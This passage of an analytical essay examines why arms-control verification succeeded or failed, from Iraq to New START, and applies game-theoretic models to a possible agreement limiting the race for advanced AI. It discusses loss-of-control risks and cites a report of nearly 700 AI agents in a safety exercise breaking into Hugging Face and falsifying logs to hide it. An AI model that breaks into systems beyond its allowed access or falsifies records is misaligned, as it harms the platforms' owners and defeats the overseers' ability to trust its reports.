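Coe and Vaynman compare this argument with the record of three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States was also helping people trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search could show his enemies how to reach him. The CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took Iraq's obstruction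 as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman claim that the two sides would have avoided this war if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That is hard to establish because some American leaders may have wanted to remove him anyway. There is much stronger evidence that he feared the inspections themselves.

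Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. The British Admiralty called inspections of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because it did not want other countries to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, when political changes led Germany and Japan to abandon them even though ships were easy to count.

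A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The physicist Leo Szilard, whom Tomasik quotes, had suggested that a state might give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing a surprise attack.

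The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the problem with inspections arose in each period, but not how much of this spending it caused.

### Inspections that both sides could accept

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. NATO feared Soviet missiles aimed at western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared American missiles in West Germany that could reach their territory within minutes. Each side gave up its own missiles so that the other would do the same.

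These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

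By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, also complaining that China had never been bound by it.

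A change of Soviet leader, as well as better-designed inspections, may help explain the treaty's success. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, and he may have judged the risks of inspection to be small because he wanted a deal. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes a later book in which Vaynman herself argues that changes of leader and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible.

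### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because it objected to having American inspectors at its nuclear sites while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. It promised to keep to the limits.

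In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted the offer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* quotes an American official calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". The United States wants to include China, which has over 600 warheads and is building more. China says the two larger powers should make cuts first, and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

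The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both countries saw a need to start talks as soon as possible, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The talks had still not begun by late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, the Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, a Russian deputy foreign minister saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

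It is too early to tell whether the end of the treaty has set off an arms race. The Russian news report *Гатилов*, in Kommersant, notes that Moscow had said it would continue to observe the limits. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* cites a Stockholm research institute's estimates that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026 and the United States had about 1,770. Both figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they don't prove that either side cheated, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each side has to rely more on such estimates.

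The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other before missile tests and run centres that exchange urgent messages around the clock. China has a similar agreement on missile tests with Russia but not with the United States, although it gave voluntary warning of two tests in 2024 and 2026. The article suggests a three-way agreement on warnings as a feasible next step. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, which China would be unlikely to exceed even if it loaded all its launchers. Coe and Vaynman's argument gives some support to limiting missiles and bombers rather than warheads, because satellites can count silos and bombers much more easily than the warheads inside a missile. But mobile launchers are harder to find, and the European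 Council on Foreign Relations warns that a limit without formal checks could become unstable.

### What policymakers can learn from the record

Negotiators can start by limiting things rivals can already observe, such as warships or missile silos. Where they need inspections, they can choose places with few other secrets, or use instruments that reveal only whether a site is following the rules. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only that, but each side would have to trust that the other couldn't infiltrate the inspection team, as the CIA did in Iraq. Many useful technologies complicate all of these methods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to restrict the civilian ones.

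Checks on compliance also need to last as long as the limits do. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended 13 years before the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and inspections under New START stopped nearly six years before the treaty expired. Negotiators could start work on a successor treaty while inspections continue, and could decide early which other countries must eventually join.

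Detecting a violation achieves little if no one responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that the American government tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, because the United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia of violating it. The Montreal Protocol had the advantage that members could respond by withholding trade or money without ending the agreement.

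These lessons come from a biased sample, because rivals mostly sign agreements they already expect to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that states comply with most treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Suppose rivals sign agreements in the 20 easiest of 100 disputes and keep 18 of them. That 90% success rate is almost no evidence about how they would do in the other 80. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by studying failed talks as well as successful ones. But they had to rely on what officials wrote to judge how dangerous inspections seemed, and officials who oppose a deal for other reasons may use secrecy as an excuse.

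The agreements described here are also famous, and historians know much more about how they turned out than about deals that rivals considered and dropped. Undiscovered cheating also makes the record look better than it is. In 1978, most outside observers could reasonably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

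## Can rivals agree to limit the race for advanced AI?

The arms treaties that worked best covered things rivals could count from outside, such as battleships and missile silos. AI systems are harder to count, and the side that builds the most powerful one first might never need the other's cooperation again. Tomasik (2013) argued in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* that a race to build AGI would make a bad outcome more likely in two ways. Rivals would take more risks, because a side that skimps on safety improves its odds of winning. They would also become more hostile, which would make them more inclined to use AI as a weapon and less willing to build AI that gives weight to each other's values.

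Tomasik was less sure about a third argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that racing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. They would also withhold what they learned about making AI more powerful, so secrecy might slow the race as well as make it less safe.

He expected governments to take over AI development eventually, and thought this could be better than a race among a dozen private companies, which might be unable to coordinate. Private companies still build the leading systems in 2026, so an agreement would have to restrain competition between companies as well as between the United States and China.

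### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the pressure to skimp on safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

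Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *g*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *g*. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − *g* to the other team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of hostility. The other team will choose whichever is worth more, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than *g*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full hostility (*e* = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If hostility falls by half, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

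The next table gives the average chance of disaster in equilibrium when every level of skill from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

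More teams, more hostility and, more surprisingly, more information about skill all increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and stronger teams take more risks to stay ahead. If skill varies twice as much, two fully hostile teams face no chance of disaster when neither knows either team's skill, a 33% chance when each knows only its own, and a 42% chance when each knows both.

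This result matters for any agreement that relies on openness, because inspectors who reveal how close a rival is to winning could make the race more dangerous, even if they also show that the rival is keeping its promises. But the model assumes that teams are already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that it leaves out why teams invest in racing at all.

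### Which game is the race?

Whether rivals can agree not to race depends on how they value four outcomes. Suppose each side values its own victory at 100, joint restraint at 60, a catastrophe at 0 and its rival's victory at *v*. If only one side races, it causes a catastrophe with probability *q* and otherwise wins, so the expected value is 100(1 − *q*) for the side that races and *v*(1 − *q*) for the side that holds back. If both race, a catastrophe happens with probability *r* and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so the expected value for each side is (1 − *r*)(100 + *v*)/2.

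| Assumptions | Both hold back | Lone racer | Side that holds back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 20%, *r* = 40%, *v* = 0 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 50%, *r* = 70%, *v* = 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 15 | Trust dilemma |
| *q* = 20%, *r* = 40%, *v* = 70 | 60 | 80 | 56 | 51 | Chicken |

When racing is more dangerous, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Racing alone now has an expected payoff of only 50, so each side would rather hold back if its rival does too. In the game of Chicken, each side wants to race alone but would rather let its rival win than race as well and double the risk.

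Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma. They address people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and infer that racing would defeat its own purpose, for three reasons:

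- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished.
- An AI that could overpower any army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to give one state such a lead, so its makers would have little time to learn how to control it.
- Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

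Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer joint restraint as long as the chance of these disasters is not negligible, but a non-negligible chance is not always enough. In the example above, a lone racer prefers to hold back only if racing has more than a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The argument is much stronger for a state that mainly wants to be safe. If victory is worth only 65 to such a state, because dominating others would add little to its security, a risk of about 8% is enough. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to be safe, but a government that wants to spread its values across the world might not.

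Even a cautious state may race if it distrusts its rival. In one example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of loss of control, but that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. They would hold back if they put China's chance below 10%.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, leave open which game describes the race. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because the AGI is more dangerous.

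Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If *c* is below 24, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, they face what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. A country should then keep to the normal pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 24/*c*. This threshold is 80% when *c* is 30 and 40% when *c* is 60, so fear of a shared catastrophe can make up for some lack of trust.

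A game of Chicken can't occur in this model, because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival has already accelerated faces no extra danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second racer added to the risk.

They also consider countries that choose whether to accelerate in every round until someone builds AGI. With *c* = 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If one country's acceleration leads both to accelerate from then on, and they earn the same before AGI at either pace, cooperation can last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 10/24, or about 42%. As in other contests that end the game, repetition stops helping once AGI is likely to arrive soon.

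Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a game that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy leads to mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first all make the rivalry worse in Root's models. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or a loss of control.

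All these researchers think the prospects for a deal depend on how dangerous the rivals believe the race is. Both sides must be sufficiently worried. If one side puts the risk of catastrophe from a lone racer at 20% and the other puts it at 50%, as in the first two rows of the table, the less worried side will race whatever the other does. The other will expect this and race too, although it would have preferred joint restraint. This disagreement is partly about facts, so research on the dangers could help settle it if both governments believe the results.

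### Limits that rivals can check

The most direct proposal is a treaty that limits how rivals train the most powerful AI systems, with checks on the chips and data centres they use. These checks can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example above, a side that races in secret gets 80 if nobody notices. If its rival finds out in time to race on equal terms, each gets 30. A side that cheats therefore gets 80 − 50*t* on average, where *t* is the chance that its rival finds out in time, so it gains nothing by cheating if *t* is at least 40%.

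In the trust dilemma, checks work by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. A side should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts only 40% sure, but inspectors who would catch four in five secret projects find nothing. It should then be about 77% sure, which is enough for it to hold back.

Checks alone cannot enforce an agreement in the game of Chicken. A side that catches its rival racing still gets a higher payoff by holding back (56) than by joining in (51), so the rival can break the agreement openly. The treaty would need another penalty, such as a loss of trade.

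Katzke and Futerman think a state could not easily hide a superintelligence project. With current methods, the project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence. To protect military secrets, states could keep the computers that train the largest models separate from those that run AI for their armed forces.

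In the RAND essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe make the strongest objection to such an agreement. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look the same and are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and commercial secrets. The same problem has defeated many earlier attempts at arms control.

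Katzke and Futerman accept the objection for AI in general but not for superintelligence, which no economy depends on because nobody has built it. Their reply works only if inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary commercial one. That may be difficult, because companies use very large data centres to train the general-purpose models they sell. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, then after three years developers could train a model within a fixed limit that would originally have required eight times that limit.

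Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or special hardware. It would not try to control AI itself. Companies would have a reason to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut others out of profitable markets. The cartel might make later treaties on military AI possible, but it would not stop a company from racing to build a dangerous civilian system.

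The political scientist Sarah Kreps objects to slowing down at all. In her essay in the same collection, she argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI and may act on a wrong guess, so a faster and more open race might be safer. If such a period carried a 3% risk of war each year, lengthening it from five years to fifteen would raise the total risk from 14% to 37%. Slowing down would be worthwhile only if it reduced other dangers by more than that increase. Miles Brundage argues in his own essay that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, as he thinks AI companies already do. The 2016 model also counts against Kreps's view, since it finds that rivals who know each other's position are usually in more danger than rivals who know nothing.

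### A shared project

Rivals could also build advanced AI together. Katzke and Futerman note that some writers have proposed a single international project. The partners would have no one to race against, and they could decide in advance how to share the benefits.

Such a project could easily be better than a race but worse than restraint. Suppose an equal share of victory is worth 62 to each side, as on Tomasik's frontier between the welfarists and the ecologists. A race is worth 30 to each side in the prisoner's dilemma above, so a shared project would be better than a race even with a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. But joint restraint is worth 60, so the project would be better than restraint only if the chance of catastrophe were below about 3%. The partners might therefore do best to agree on a shared project and then wait until they knew how to make it safe.

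The biggest obstacle is a commitment problem. Whoever houses the computers and runs the system can seize it as it nears completion and take 100 instead of 62. A partner that expects this will refuse to join, or will keep a secret project of its own. The partners could place the computers in a neutral country or require several authorities to approve each important step, but anyone who controlled a sufficiently advanced AI for a few days might be able to ignore those arrangements. A successful project would also give its managers the unchecked power that people fear in a world government.

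### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state might also hold back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to race ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires no treaty, and states can rely on their existing spies instead of inspectors.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with 40 because it has wasted its effort. If sabotage works with probability *m*, racing alone is worth 80 − 40*m*, which is no better than mutual restraint if *m* is at least 50%. The threat of sabotage is believable because the other side would get nothing if the racer won, so it has little to lose by attacking.

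Threatening to attack a rival that seeks supremacy through AI is dangerous, because a state that thinks it is about to lose everything may attack on weak evidence. Nobody has defined the point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for supremacy. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side mistook a commercial training run for such a bid and attacked, the chance of at least one unjustified attack within ten years would be about 40%. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might wrongly expect to keep the conflict limited.

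Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, considers how states could discourage these attacks. They could protect or hide their facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals reassurance, such as a share of the technology. Retaliation is difficult because a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. Hiding facilities makes sabotage less likely to succeed but makes a treaty harder to verify.

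Deterrence would be less dangerous if losing the race mattered less. Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To destroy a rival's weapons in one strike, a state would need a very complex plan that it could never test, and the rival could use decoys and move its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear power that came second could still prevent an invasion. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives whatever happens, so a milder defeat weakens the case for accelerating. If coming second is worth 60 points instead of 20, a country that accelerates alone gains 12 points instead of 24. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, and they may not share Fearon's view.

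Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. These preparations could make coming second less frightening, even without an agreement between rivals. They would offer less protection against a loss of control over AI, which could harm every country however well it had prepared for its rivals.

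### Steps by companies in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to allow such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. The news site ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry did not need to slow down.

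Evaluators help with the problem of private information, because a company's rivals can learn from them whether it is keeping its safety promises. A company can bring in evaluators on its own because doing so slows it down only a little. Slowing down alone could mean losing the race, so a company that promises to do so needs its rivals to make the same promise and some way to hold them to it. Companies that agree to slow down together may also run into antitrust law, which, as Tomasik notes, exists to keep them competing.

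Later that month President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks mainly its reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an actor gains 20 points by breaking an agreement and racing alone. Even if auditors were certain to catch it, damage to its reputation would deter it only if that damage were worth at least 20 points. The accord also does nothing to reassure an American company that fears a Chinese competitor.

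### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two countries had done little together on the subject since 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. After a summit in Washington in September, both governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which schedule the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

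The incident channel addresses the danger that one government will mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If agents like these from one country shut down a hospital in the other, its government might think it was under attack, and both governments would want to correct that mistake.

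But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so a message through the channel is convincing only if the other side can check it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this. The channel could prevent an accidental war, but it does not commit either country to developing AI more slowly or safely.

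On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also by ChinaTechNews.com's staff, he expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could make both sides' systems safer without limiting either. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

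The two leaders met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions no major breakthrough, only a Chinese statement promising more cooperation on AI. The talks fell within the November deadline, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

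The promise about military decisions would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that does not, and its owner might switch between the two by changing the software. The promise's scope is also uncertain. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions", and the second wording could leave smaller attacks to machines. Each country might still keep the promise because it fears losing control of its own weapons, but then it would have acted the same way without an agreement.

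Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own.

These controls don't require trust, and the 2016 model gives one argument for them: a developer that is further ahead has more time for safety work. In the model, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% when the teams are fully hostile. But the leader must use its lead to improve safety, and the controls may persuade China that it has to act before it falls too far behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA quotes, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which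 makes cooperation harder. If so, the United States could offer to relax some controls in return for limits that both countries can check. In his account of the summit, Bessent treated the chip restrictions and the military promise as separate matters.

The understanding between the two governments also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". But Trump has about two years left in office, and a limit on advanced AI would have to bind his successors too. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still to settle.
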